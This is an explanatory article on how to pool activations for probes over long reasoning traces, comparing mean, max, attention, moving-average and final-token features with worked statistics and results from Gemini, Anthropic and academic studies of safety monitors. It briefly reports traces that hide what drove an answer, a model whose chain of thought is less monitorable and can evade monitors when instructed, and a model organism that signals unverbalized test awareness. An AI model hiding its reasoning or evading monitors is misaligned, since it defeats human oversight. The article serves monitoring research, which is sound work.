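# Choosing activation features for probing language models over long reasoning traces

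## What does a probe read in a reasoning trace?

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, carry. A researcher runs the network on many examples, records the activations, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a label from them, such as whether a statement is true or whether a request is dangerous. The network stays frozen while the probe is trained. If the probe can predict the label on examples outside its training set, the activations carry information about that label. A good probe score can't show whether the network uses that information.

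A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the token's activation at that layer, which many papers call a hidden state. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, while the 405-billion-parameter version has 126 layers and activations of 16,384 numbers.

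Most probes are linear, and the usual kind is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in an activation h by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until positive examples tend to score high and negative ones low. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes it as the normal to a boundary that separates examples with a behaviour from examples without it. For activations of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 adjustable values. That can exceed the number of labelled examples, so researchers commonly penalise large weights. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) applies the method in its simplest form, training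 a linear probe on the last token of a question, separately at each layer, to find the layer at which the answer is already available.

Probing a reasoning model is harder because the model writes a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before it answers. In 2025, VentureBeat reported from DeepSeek's model card that the updated DeepSeek-R1 averaged 23,000 tokens per question on that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition, up from 12,000 for the previous version.

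Researchers read the activations as well as the text because a trace can omit what drove the answer. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), removing influential evidence from a forecasting model's prompt changed the forecast but not the trace in 23% of high-impact cases. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (2026) also reports that Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, though the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed it to.

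A trace of 10,000 tokens, with 4,096 activation values per token at each layer, yields 40.96 million numbers at one layer and about 1.3 billion across 32 layers. The whole trace has only one label, such as "the final answer is wrong", which doesn't identify the tokens responsible. A linear probe with a separate weight for every number at one layer would need about 41 million weights. It also wouldn't work on another trace, which may have 7,000 or 15,000 tokens and will have different content at position 3,000. The probe therefore needs a summary feature, a vector or score whose size does not depend on the length of the trace.

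### One formula for most summaries

The summaries in use look more varied than they are. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, who built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, fit most existing designs into one sequence of steps. Transform each token's activation (often by leaving it as it is), give each token a weight, aggregate the tokens, and read out a score. With no transformation and a plain sum as the aggregation, the summary is

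z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_T h_T = Σ a_t h_t

Here T is the number of tokens, h_t is the activation at token t, and the weights a_t add up to 1. The vector z has 4,096 numbers whether the trace has ten tokens or ten thousand. The probe's score is w·z + b. Choosing a summary then means choosing the weights a_t.

| Summary feature | Weight a_t on token t |
|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 1/T for every token |
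| Final-token feature | 1 for the last token, 0 for every other |
| Token-specific feature | 1 for the chosen token, 0 for every other |
| Attention probe | exp(q·h_t) / Σ_s exp(q·h_s) |

In the last row, q is a learned vector of the same length as an activation. Its dot product with h_t is the token's rating. The exponential makes each rating positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. Three tokens with ratings 2, 0 and 0 would receive weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The weights differ from trace to trace because the ratings depend on the activations.

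Max pooling comes in two versions, and neither fits the formula. One computes w·h_t + b for each token and keeps the highest score. This is equivalent to putting a weight of 1 on the top-scoring token, but that token depends on w, so you can't compute z before fitting the probe. The other version takes the maximum in each dimension across tokens. From the activations (3, 0) and (1, 5), whose mean is (2, 2.5), it produces (3, 5). The model computed that vector at neither token, and no weights adding up to 1 can produce it.

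The "softmax" probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) interpolates between the mean and the maximum of the token scores. It divides its score at each token by a constant called the temperature, then weights the token by the exponential of the result. As the temperature rises, the weighted average approaches the mean score, and as the temperature falls towards zero, it approaches the maximum.

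### Averaging vectors and averaging scores

Papers describe mean pooling in two ways. Some average the activations and score the average, while others score every token and average the scores. For a linear readout the results are identical, because multiplication by w distributes over the sum:

w·(1/T Σ h_t) + b = 1/T Σ (w·h_t + b)

McKenzie and colleagues describe their mean probe as a score based on the mean activation, which is consistent with their formula, which averages per-token scores. Averaging vectors reduces storage from 41 million numbers per trace to 4,096. Averaging scores, as Bajwa and Poesio do, keeps a score for every token, which they display as a heat map over the text.

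The identity holds for a given w, but fitting a probe on individual tokens, each given its whole trace's label, will generally produce a different direction from fitting it on averaged vectors.

It also fails when any non-linear function, even the logistic function, acts on each token before the averaging. Two tokens with scores of 6 and −2 have a mean score of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, but their separate probabilities average only 0.56. A non-linear layer applied to each token can also detect when two features occur together at the same token, which is information that averaging the activations can remove. Suppose one trace has the activations (1, 1) and (0, 0), and another has (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both average to (0.5, 0.5), so no readout of the average can tell them apart. A layer that computes max(0, x + y − 1) at each token gives 1 and 0 for the first trace and 0 and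 0 for the second.

Papers can be inconsistent about whether a probe applies its non-linear layers before or after pooling. The text of Kramár and colleagues describes a small neural network applied to the pooled vector, but their formula defines a different probe, which applies the network to each token and averages the outputs. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) states the order clearly. Its probe applies a non-linear layer to each token, takes the maximum in each dimension across tokens, and then applies a linear readout.

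### What a late activation holds

A layer uses attention to bring information from other tokens into a token's activation. In models that generate text from left to right, attention is causal, meaning that a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states formally that the activation at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t. The activation at token 200 therefore doesn't change as the model writes more, so a probe can run while the trace is still being generated. For the same reason, only late activations can reflect the whole trace.

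The final token therefore looks like a summary of the text before it, and one theoretical result seems to support this strongly. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that for almost all parameter settings, two different inputs never give the same activation at the last token. In principle, that one vector identifies the entire preceding text.

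But a linear probe may not be able to find the difference between two vectors. The activations at the last token of two traces may differ only slightly, in a direction that has no consistent relation to the label. Nikolaou and colleagues recover a text from the activations at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last position alone to future work. The last activation also does not have to contain everything in easily readable form, because the model can attend back to earlier tokens. The activation at any one position mainly has to help predict what comes next. Sarfati and colleagues describe the earlier context within a single activation as "compressed and filtered", and they pool over many positions for that reason.

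Theoretical work on information loss supports the same conclusion, though surprisingly it suggests that tokens near the end are the most affected. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) analyses the routes by which a token can influence the last activation of the final layer. Early tokens have many such routes, through all the positions in between, whereas the last token has only one. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) discusses a related effect called representational collapse, in which information about tokens near the end of a long sequence tends to disappear. Both analyses rely on simplifying assumptions, and neither measures what a probe loses on a real trace. They don't contradict the uniqueness proof, since activations can get ever closer without becoming identical.

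### Three targets

Which tokens deserve weight depends on what the label describes.

A probe may read a property of the whole trace, such as whether the model considers cheating anywhere in it. Any token can then be evidence. McKenzie and colleagues, who use probes to detect conversations in which a model's actions could have serious consequences, suggest that this judgement often needs context from every token, which would favour a summary over all of them. But if a property depends on one short passage, averaging over thousands of other tokens dilutes it.

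A future outcome is not in the text that the probe reads. Chrabąszcz and colleagues predict from the prompt and the trace whether the final response will be harmful. In 3 to 12% of their samples, depending on the model and dataset, the trace looked safe but the response was harmful, so a label based on the trace would have been wrong. The activation summary may use only tokens that precede the outcome. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a forecast would prove correct, and in their experiments on the GLM models they cut the trace before the final answer block.

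The remaining possibility is that the probe reads the model's state at one moment. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) labels the end of every sentence according to whether the model has made no guess, an intermediate guess or its final guess. Its probe uses only a window of recent sentences up to that point, because pooling over everything so far would mix early steps with late ones. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the probes read the activation at the end of each reasoning step. Their labels include the number of brackets still open in a bracket-matching task and the arithmetic operation in a step of a word problem. Labeling each step largely removes the mismatch between one label and 41 million numbers, but someone has to produce those labels.

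Some studies try to measure a momentary state using only a trace-level label. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained attention probes to predict a model's final multiple-choice answer, to find out which answer it favours at each point of its trace. They trained on random prefixes, then applied the probe to every prefix of new traces to get a running readout (a score recomputed as the trace grows). But the label is the same at token 50 and at token 5,000, so by itself it cannot distinguish an answer already settled from one that the text so far only makes likely. For comparison, they therefore also cut the trace at intermediate points and made the model answer immediately.

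### Measuring a probe's errors

Suppose a probe scores eight traces for the label "the final answer is wrong". The four traces with wrong answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the four with right answers score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

Using the probe to raise an alarm requires a threshold on its score. At 0.5, the probe flags three of the four wrong answers, so its false-negative rate, the share of positive cases it misses, is 25%. It also flags one of the four right answers, so its false-positive rate, the share of negative cases it flags, is 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but increases the false-negative rate to 50%.

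AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The eight traces form 16 pairs of a wrong and a right answer, and the wrong answer scores higher in 13 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. Halving every score would not change the AUROC, but the probe would then flag nothing at a threshold of 0.5.

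A probe with a high AUROC can therefore still have poor error rates. The attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets, but at a false-positive rate of 1% their best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases. At those rates, a probe run on 100,000 harmless conversations and 100 high-stakes ones would raise 1,043 alarms, of which 43 would be correct. Kramár and colleagues account for this problem by choosing the threshold that minimises a weighted error on validation data, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security.

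## What do averages and maxima over all tokens keep, and what do they lose?

Mean pooling over all tokens of a trace can reveal a shift too faint to detect at any one token, provided that most tokens share it. Max pooling hardly responds to a faint shift, but it can reveal a strong one that occurs at only a handful of tokens.

### Dilution, calculated

Take a trained probe that gives each of T tokens a score. In a negative trace, every score is random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise at each token is independent of the noise at the others. In a positive trace, k of the tokens score higher by s. On average, the mean score of a positive trace is then higher by ks/T. The noise in that mean has a standard deviation of only 1/√T, because independent errors partly cancel. Dividing the shift by the noise gives the signal-to-noise ratio of mean pooling:

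(ks/T) ÷ (1/√T) = ks/√T

In a hypothetical trace of 10,000 tokens, √T is 100. A shift of 0.05 on every token gives a ratio of 10,000 × 0.05 / 100 = 5 and an AUROC above 0.999, even though a shift that small is undetectable at a single token. A shift of 8 on five tokens gives a ratio of 5 × 8 / 100 = 0.4 and an AUROC of 0.61. Each of those five shifts is obvious by itself, but averaging over all 10,000 tokens dilutes them.

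Unlike the average, the maximum preserves a large shift in one token but mostly loses a small shift in every token. In a trace of 10,000 tokens, noise alone produces a maximum score of about 3.9, varying by about 0.3 between traces. A token shifted by 8 almost always exceeds that, so the AUROC is practically 1. Raising every token's score by 0.05 raises the maximum by only 0.05, which gives an AUROC of 0.55.

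Statisticians have worked out roughly where each summary stops being efficient. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, consider n measurements that are all noise, except that a small fraction may have a raised mean. If fewer than about √n measurements carry a weak signal, they make no noticeable difference to a sum. The maximum is as sensitive as any test can be only if fewer than about the fourth root of n carry the signal. For 10,000 tokens the two limits are 100 and 10, but these numbers are rough because the theorems concern very large n. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, prove similar results for regression, with a sum of squares in place of the plain sum. They find that between the limits, both methods are less sensitive than the best possible test and sometimes fail completely.

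For that middle range, both papers recommend "higher criticism", a method the statistician John Tukey proposed. It counts how many values exceed a threshold and compares the count with the number expected by chance. In Tukey's example, a psychologist finds 11 significant results in 250 tests, but chance alone would yield 12.5 on average at the 5% level. Higher criticism ignores where the high values are. The relevant tokens of a reasoning trace may be next to each other in one sentence, and averages over short stretches can make use of that closeness.

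### Correlated tokens

Assuming independent noise makes the mean look better than it is. Neighbouring tokens share a sentence and a topic, and each activation depends on the tokens before it, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. Suppose the 10,000 tokens form 100 blocks of 100, with identical noise within each block. The mean then averages only 100 independent values, so its noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.01, and the signal-to-noise ratio for the faint shift on every token falls from 5 to 0.5. The effect is about the same if the noise has a correlation of 0.98 between neighbouring tokens that decays geometrically with distance.

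The mean does even worse on the five strong tokens, with a ratio of 0.04. The correlation helps the maximum, though, because the highest of 100 independent noise values is only about 2.5. Arias-Castro and colleagues point out that a known pattern of correlation can be removed before testing, but plain mean pooling doesn't do this. If a topic raises the score of every token in a trace, averaging within that trace won't remove the effect.

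### Which tokens to average

Leaving out tokens that can't carry the signal reduces dilution. Bajwa and Poesio pool only over selected tokens, a set they call the detection mask. They credit their averaging of token scores to *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). In the invented example, a mask that kept 500 of the 10,000 tokens, including the five strong ones, would raise the ratio from 0.4 to 1.8.

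Shifting five tokens by 8 raises the mean by the same amount as shifting 800 tokens by 0.05. The two cases can't be told apart from the mean alone, but a heat map of the token scores usually shows the difference.

Experiments on ordinary text only loosely fit this arithmetic. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares mean pooling with reading the last token. Averaging raised the AUROC for review sentiment by 0.006 to 0.015 in three models, though none of the gains was statistically significant, and lowered it for truthfulness. The paper's suggested explanation is that sentiment is spread over the whole review. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares both methods with max pooling for detecting environmental, social and governance content. Max pooling did best on the social and governance tasks, perhaps because only a few tokens carried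 a strong signal, while the last token did best on the environmental task.

### Longer traces have higher maxima

Every additional token is another chance for noise to produce a high score. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the expected maximum is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean for 1,000 tokens, 3.9 for 10,000 and 4.4 for 100,000. Donoho and Jin give the growth as √(2 log n) for a large number of tokens n, which is somewhat too high at these lengths (4.3 instead of 3.9 for 10,000 tokens).

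The increase has a large effect on false alarms when a threshold set on short traces is reused on longer ones. Suppose noise exceeds the threshold in 1% of 1,000-token traces. A trace of 10,000 tokens has ten times as many chances to exceed it, so the false-positive rate becomes 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. At 100,000 tokens it is 63%. A researcher who knows the trace length can keep the rate at 1% by raising the threshold from 4.3 at 1,000 tokens to 5.2 at 100,000. A token shifted by 8 would still exceed it easily.

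Max pooling may do worse on real scores than on normally distributed ones. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* warns that max pooling is more sensitive to outliers than mean pooling, and a longer trace is more likely to contain an extreme score unrelated to the label.

A fixed threshold causes the opposite problem for the mean. Suppose a harmful request of 1,000 tokens scores 3 on average, ordinary text scores −1, and the threshold is 0. The probe flags the request when it stands alone. With 899,000 tokens of ordinary text added, the mean falls to −0.996, close to the −1 of a harmless prompt, and the probe misses the request even though this example contains no noise.

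The maximum discussed so far is taken over token scores. Taking the maximum separately in each dimension of the activation, before applying the probe, can lose the signal. Suppose the shift of 8 is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, each with noise of standard deviation 1. The shift in each dimension is then 8/√4,096, or 0.125, which would barely change the maximum over 10,000 tokens.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared max and mean pooling for detecting hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Max pooling did worse than mean pooling in nine of twelve settings when the raw activations were pooled before a small neural network was applied, but better in all twelve when the network was applied to each token first. With Llama 3.3 70B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, applying the network first raised max pooling's score from 0.880 to 0.937 and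 left mean pooling's almost unchanged, at 0.913 and 0.911. The reversal may occur because the network can combine a signal scattered across a token's activations into one number, which max pooling can then preserve.

### Averages over short stretches

The maximum of rolling means, which McKenzie and colleagues introduced for activation probes, is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. It averages the scores over every window of w consecutive tokens (tokens 1 to w, then 2 to w + 1, and so on) and keeps the largest average.

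Averaging over windows before taking the maximum can help when the signal is confined to a short passage. Suppose a trace of 10,000 tokens has independent noise with standard deviation 1, and 40 consecutive tokens are shifted by 2. The overall mean has a signal-to-noise ratio of only 0.8. The plain maximum does little better, because the highest of the 40 tokens typically reaches 4.2 and noise elsewhere reaches 3.9. Averaging over a 40-token window cuts the noise to a standard deviation of 0.16, so the passage scores about 2, while the highest noise-only window scores at most about 0.6. In a 400-token window, the same passage averages only 0.2, close to what noise alone can reach.

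An exponential moving average replaces the window with weights that fade into the past. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used it at Anthropic to detect prompts that try to extract instructions for biological weapons. With s_t for the probability that the probe assigns at token t, the average starts at 0 and follows

EMA_t = α·s_t + (1 − α)·EMA_{t−1}

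The final score is the highest EMA_t in the text. They set α to 0.5, which worked best in preliminary experiments, so the current token has a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, and the next 1/8. The last five tokens together have 97% of the weight. A single token with a score of 1 among zeros produces a final score of 0.5, and three in a row produce 0.875. This smooths independent noise about as much as averaging three tokens does, so the final score behaves much more like a maximum than a mean. It is easy to compute while a model writes because the program stores only the current average and the highest one so far.

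Cunningham and colleagues chose this design because dangerous content may make up a tiny part of a long prompt. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and compared the probes with separate language models trained as classifiers. They scored both with a version of AUROC that emphasises false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, the range in which a deployed monitor would have to operate. The plain mean did worse than the smallest classifier, which used 0.6% as much compute as the largest. The moving-average probe performed between classifiers that used 2% and 9% as much compute as the largest.

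This method trains the probe on averaged activations but then uses it to score single tokens, and such a mismatch can hurt performance. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, directions fitted at the last token did worse in all six comparisons when the highest token score decided the result, losing up to 0.10 AUROC. Directions computed from mean activations and scored by the maximum also never beat the last token. These results are evidence against switching the summary after training, but they don't show how well a probe would do if it were trained using the maximum.

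McKenzie and colleagues also found evidence against using local maxima in general. They tested probes on conversations and medical texts, whose stakes often depend on every part of the text. The mean, softmax and attention probes beat both the plain maximum and the maximum of rolling means over 40 tokens. The maxima came close only on a set of medical dialogues, where specific words may have been enough to indicate the stakes.

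### Gemini probes on prompts of 900,000 tokens

Kramár and colleagues ran the most demanding test of length, using probes that detect cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They took activations from the model's middle layer. The training mixture they list contains 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 multi-turn attack conversations. They trained each probe design from 100 random starting points, then used validation data to pick the best version and set its threshold. Neither the training data nor the validation data contained long prompts.

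Long prompts appeared only in the test. To make ordinary long prompts, the researchers surrounded real coding queries with code from related GitHub repositories. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For the long attacks, they put a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens.

Besides the linear mean and the moving average, they tested attention probes with a small neural network in front and several heads, each with its own learned weights, and built two new designs. MultiMax takes the highest token value for each head and adds these values together. The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and keeps the highest average. Because the attention weight in each window is divided among ten tokens instead of 900,000, this avoids the dilution that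 affects ordinary attention weights on long inputs.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 1.05% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 0.3% | 3.53% |
| Linear, moving average then maximum | 1.73% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.01% | 8.63% |
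| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.3% | 5.35% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 1.12% | 38.14% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 0.7% | 2.64% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 0.6% | 2.38% |

The linear mean goes from missing one short attack in seven to missing practically every long one. Ordinary attention fails in the same way. (The text of the study describes this as "overtriggering" on long inputs, but the table shows missed attacks and not a single false alarm on long prompts.)

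The maxima detect the attacks but also raise many false alarms on long prompts. The moving-average probe flagged about 1% of short ordinary prompts but 13.55% of long ones (110 of 812). MultiMax with 20 heads flagged 667 of the 812. The noise calculation predicts that false alarms increase with length, though the moving-average probe's increase is far smaller than it would be if tokens were independent. In that case, a hundredfold increase in length would raise a 1% rate to 63%.

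Some of the errors come from the choice of threshold. When Kramár and colleagues reduced the weight on missed attacks from 5 to 1, which favours higher thresholds, the moving-average probe's false alarms on long prompts fell to 4.19%, and its missed long attacks rose only to 4.76%. The 99.13% error rate for the mean also depends on a threshold chosen on short prompts. The mean may still contain some trace of the attack, which a threshold chosen for long prompts might detect.

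The weighted error combines nine test sets and gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. The linear mean therefore ranks above the moving average, despite missing nearly every long attack. Someone who cared mostly about catching attacks would rank the moving average higher.

The selected rolling probe is the best compromise in the table among designs trained only on short prompts. When the researchers resampled their training runs, it beat ordinary attention more than 99% of the time, but its lead over other new designs is much less certain. The long-attack miss rates of the probes trained on short prompts are consistent with a test set of 231 prompts, although the study's dataset table lists 1,718. On 231 prompts, 3.03% is seven missed attacks and 1.73% is four, and that difference is too small to support a ranking. Although the selected probe solved the length problem,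 it is still not a reliable detector, because it missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

Training on long prompts reduced the share of long attacks that ordinary attention missed from 87.88% to 1.34%, so the attention design can handle such inputs if the training data include them. But the activations no longer fit in the memory of the researchers' accelerators, and constantly loading data made training 22 times as expensive. Changing the pooling step achieved nearly the same weighted error without the added expense.

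The advantage of the maxima depends on how much longer the test texts are than the training texts. On public datasets where both came from the same distribution, Kramár and colleagues report a median AUROC of 0.975 for ordinary attention and 0.969 for its MultiMax variants, using the smaller Gemma 2 9B. Their linear mean did poorly there too, at 0.814 against 0.944 for an earlier logistic regression. They attribute this to training settings they had tuned for larger probes, so the linear mean in the Gemini study may also have done better with other settings. Poor tuning can't explain its collapse on long prompts, though, because the same trained probe caught 86% of the short attacks.

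### From prompts to reasoning traces

Kramár and colleagues classified user inputs rather than reasoning traces, and they leave probes on the model's own output to future work. Traces are also usually much shorter than their long prompts. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 23,000 tokens on AIME questions, about a fortieth of the length of those prompts. In a trace of that length, a mean would dilute a short passage less but still substantially, since 100 tokens would have 0.4% of the weight.

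The padding also makes the prompts a special case. Repository code is unlikely to mention the attack, whereas a model that makes a decision early in its reasoning may refer back to that decision for thousands of tokens. Averaging preserves a signal much better when it is spread across many tokens, which would fit the finding of Chrabąszcz and colleagues that max and average pooling behave similarly on reasoning traces.

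Longer traces tend to have higher maximum scores, so max pooling can seem to detect wrong answers when it only reflects length. Suppose a model writes 20,000 tokens when its answer is wrong and 10,000 when it is right, and the token scores are independent noise from the same distribution in both cases. Among the 30,000 tokens of one wrong and one right trace, the highest score is equally likely to be at any token, so it falls in the wrong trace two times out of three. The maximum then reaches an AUROC of 0.67 although the activations contain no information about the answer. Researchers who use max pooling on traces of different lengths should therefore check how well length alone predicts the label, or compare traces of similar length.

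## When is the final token enough?

Reading a single fixed position avoids problems with both averages and maxima. Averages dilute the signal with uninformative tokens, and maxima are more likely to pick up a high score from noise as the trace gets longer. The usual choice is the final token, because only it can draw on the whole text. A researcher has to store only one vector per trace, and the probe needs no rule for combining tokens.

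Probing a fixed position can also show how early information is available. If a probe can predict an answer from the last token of the prompt, the information it uses was available before the model wrote any reasoning. An average over the trace could not show this because it includes activations from later tokens.

### The final token also predicts the next one

An activation mainly serves to predict the next token, so it also reflects what the model is about to write. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) measured this emphasis by training probes to predict the next token from the beginning of a sentence. Probes on hidden states were 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate than probes on an aggregate of attention values, the vectors that attention passes from one token to another. Averaging hidden states doesn't remove the emphasis, but it mixes the influence of many different next tokens, whereas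 a probe at one position is exposed to only one next token, which may be a full stop, a line break or a closing marker.

The forum post *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* trained probes on activations near the end of a trace to find the correct answer to two-option questions. For Gemma 2 9B, accuracy dropped suddenly at the very last token. The author explained that the last three tokens the model predicts are always the same closing symbols, so it may need no information about the answer at that point. But comparing the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B" at that token restored the accuracy. The information therefore still reached the model's output, although the probe failed to find it.

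A probe can also score well by detecting the task's format instead of the model's reasoning mode. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reaches this conclusion using activations from the last input token of Qwen3-14B.

Averaging the last few tokens doesn't reliably improve on using the last token alone. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), averages over the last 5 or 10 tokens were sometimes slightly better on one dataset and often worse on another.

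### The last prompt token

Probing the last prompt token shows what can be predicted before the reasoning starts, such as the model's answer, its next action or its chance of success. In a chat model, this token belongs to the template that software adds around the user's question, and *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) shows how much template endings differ between models. A Qwen2.5 prompt ends with a marker that closes the user's turn, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the word "assistant" and a line break. A DeepSeek-R1 prompt ends with an assistant marker, a marker that opens the reasoning and a line break. The paper therefore treats the token position as a setting, like the layer, and uses cross-validation to choose it from the last few template tokens.

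Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested how early a probe can predict whether a reasoning model will call a tool, such as a weather service. They gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B requests from two benchmarks and descriptions of the available tools, and recorded whether each model called one. They then trained a separate logistic regression for each of nine token positions at about every fourth layer. The positions were the token just before the reasoning, the first reasoning token, several points set as percentages of the trace's length, the last reasoning token, and the first token after it.

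Just before the reasoning began, the probe on the best layer reached an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The AUROC dropped around 5% of the way through the trace and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret the high score as evidence that the model encodes a decision before it deliberates. But the score might only show that the outcome is predictable from the prompt. Some prompts in the When2Call benchmark offer no tools, and the other benchmark, BFCL, mixes simple solvable requests with requests that no available tool fits. A probe that detects whether a suitable tool exists would score well even if the model chose an action much later.

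They therefore ran a causal test called steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the model runs and checks whether its behaviour changes. The direction was the mean activation before tool calls minus the mean activation before other responses, both taken just before the reasoning. At the highest strength, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether it pushed towards or away from a tool call. In one case, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music, but when steered it set the volume to 100. A direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions.

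Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran a similar experiment on answers. They used five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, which can write out their reasoning but lack the training of reasoning models. The models answered four types of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether an action is socially acceptable and whether a sentence about sports is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the activation at the colon. The probe's direction was the mean activation before "yes" answers minus the mean before "no" answers, calculated from 500 training questions.

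On 500 test questions, the AUROC exceeded 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. These scores are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the layer that did best on the test questions. Logical deduction was much harder to predict, with scores from 0.69 to 0.88. Cox and colleagues point out that reasoning improved accuracy most on this task, so the models presumably worked out the answer while writing. That explanation fits the averages across tasks, but it doesn't fit the differences between models on logical deduction:

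| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed when the trace was removed | AUROC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 62.4% | 62.2% | 2% | 0.688 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 72.4% | 83.2% | 0% | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 64.2% | 67.6% | 0% | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.4% | 88.6% | 10% | 0.778 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.4% | 89.6% | 20% | 0.878 |

AUROC was highest for Gemma 2 9B, which gained most from reasoning, and lowest for Gemma 2 2B, which gained nothing. For the fourth column, the researchers took 50 correct answers per model, replaced the trace with an ellipsis and made the model answer again. Gemma 2 2B changed only one of its 50 answers, so it hardly needed the trace, but the probe could barely predict its answer from the activation at the colon. A likely reason is that the model can attend back to the question when it writes the answer, so that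 activation doesn't have to contain the answer.

For every model and task, steering along the probe's direction reversed answers more often than steering by the same amount in a random direction. The contrast was clearest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In the smaller models, strong steering in random directions also reversed up to about half of the answers, the rate expected from random guessing. Some steered traces contained invented facts that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

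Neither steering experiment shows that the activation just before the reasoning fixes the outcome, because both teams kept adding their direction while the model wrote, including at the tokens where it stated its answer or called the tool. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that part of their effect may come from pushing the model directly towards one answer word. In Qwen3-4B, steering also worked better when the model reasoned first. On When2Call, the strongest push towards tool use reversed 62% of decisions with reasoning and 29% without it, perhaps because a trace gives the added direction more tokens to act on. A stricter test would change only the activation at the last prompt token.

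One reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, appears in both studies, and the results depend on the target. Esakkiraja and colleagues accurately predicted its tool calls before it started reasoning. When Cox and colleagues predicted its answers, the AUROC was considerably lower than for their other models on every task except anachronisms. Even on anachronisms, where the AUROC exceeded 0.9, steering changed few answers. An accurate probe at the last prompt token can therefore detect information that has little influence on the final answer, at least when influence is tested with steering this simple.

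### The first reasoning token

The first reasoning token comes only a few tokens after the end of the prompt, so it contains almost no new evidence. A probe at that token measures nearly the same thing as a probe at the end of the prompt, but their scores can be very different.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognises that someone is testing it, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They used the sign as the label. They fitted ten linear probes on the original model, which had never learned the sign's meaning, and applied them to the trained model at 11 fixed positions in the prompt, reasoning and response.

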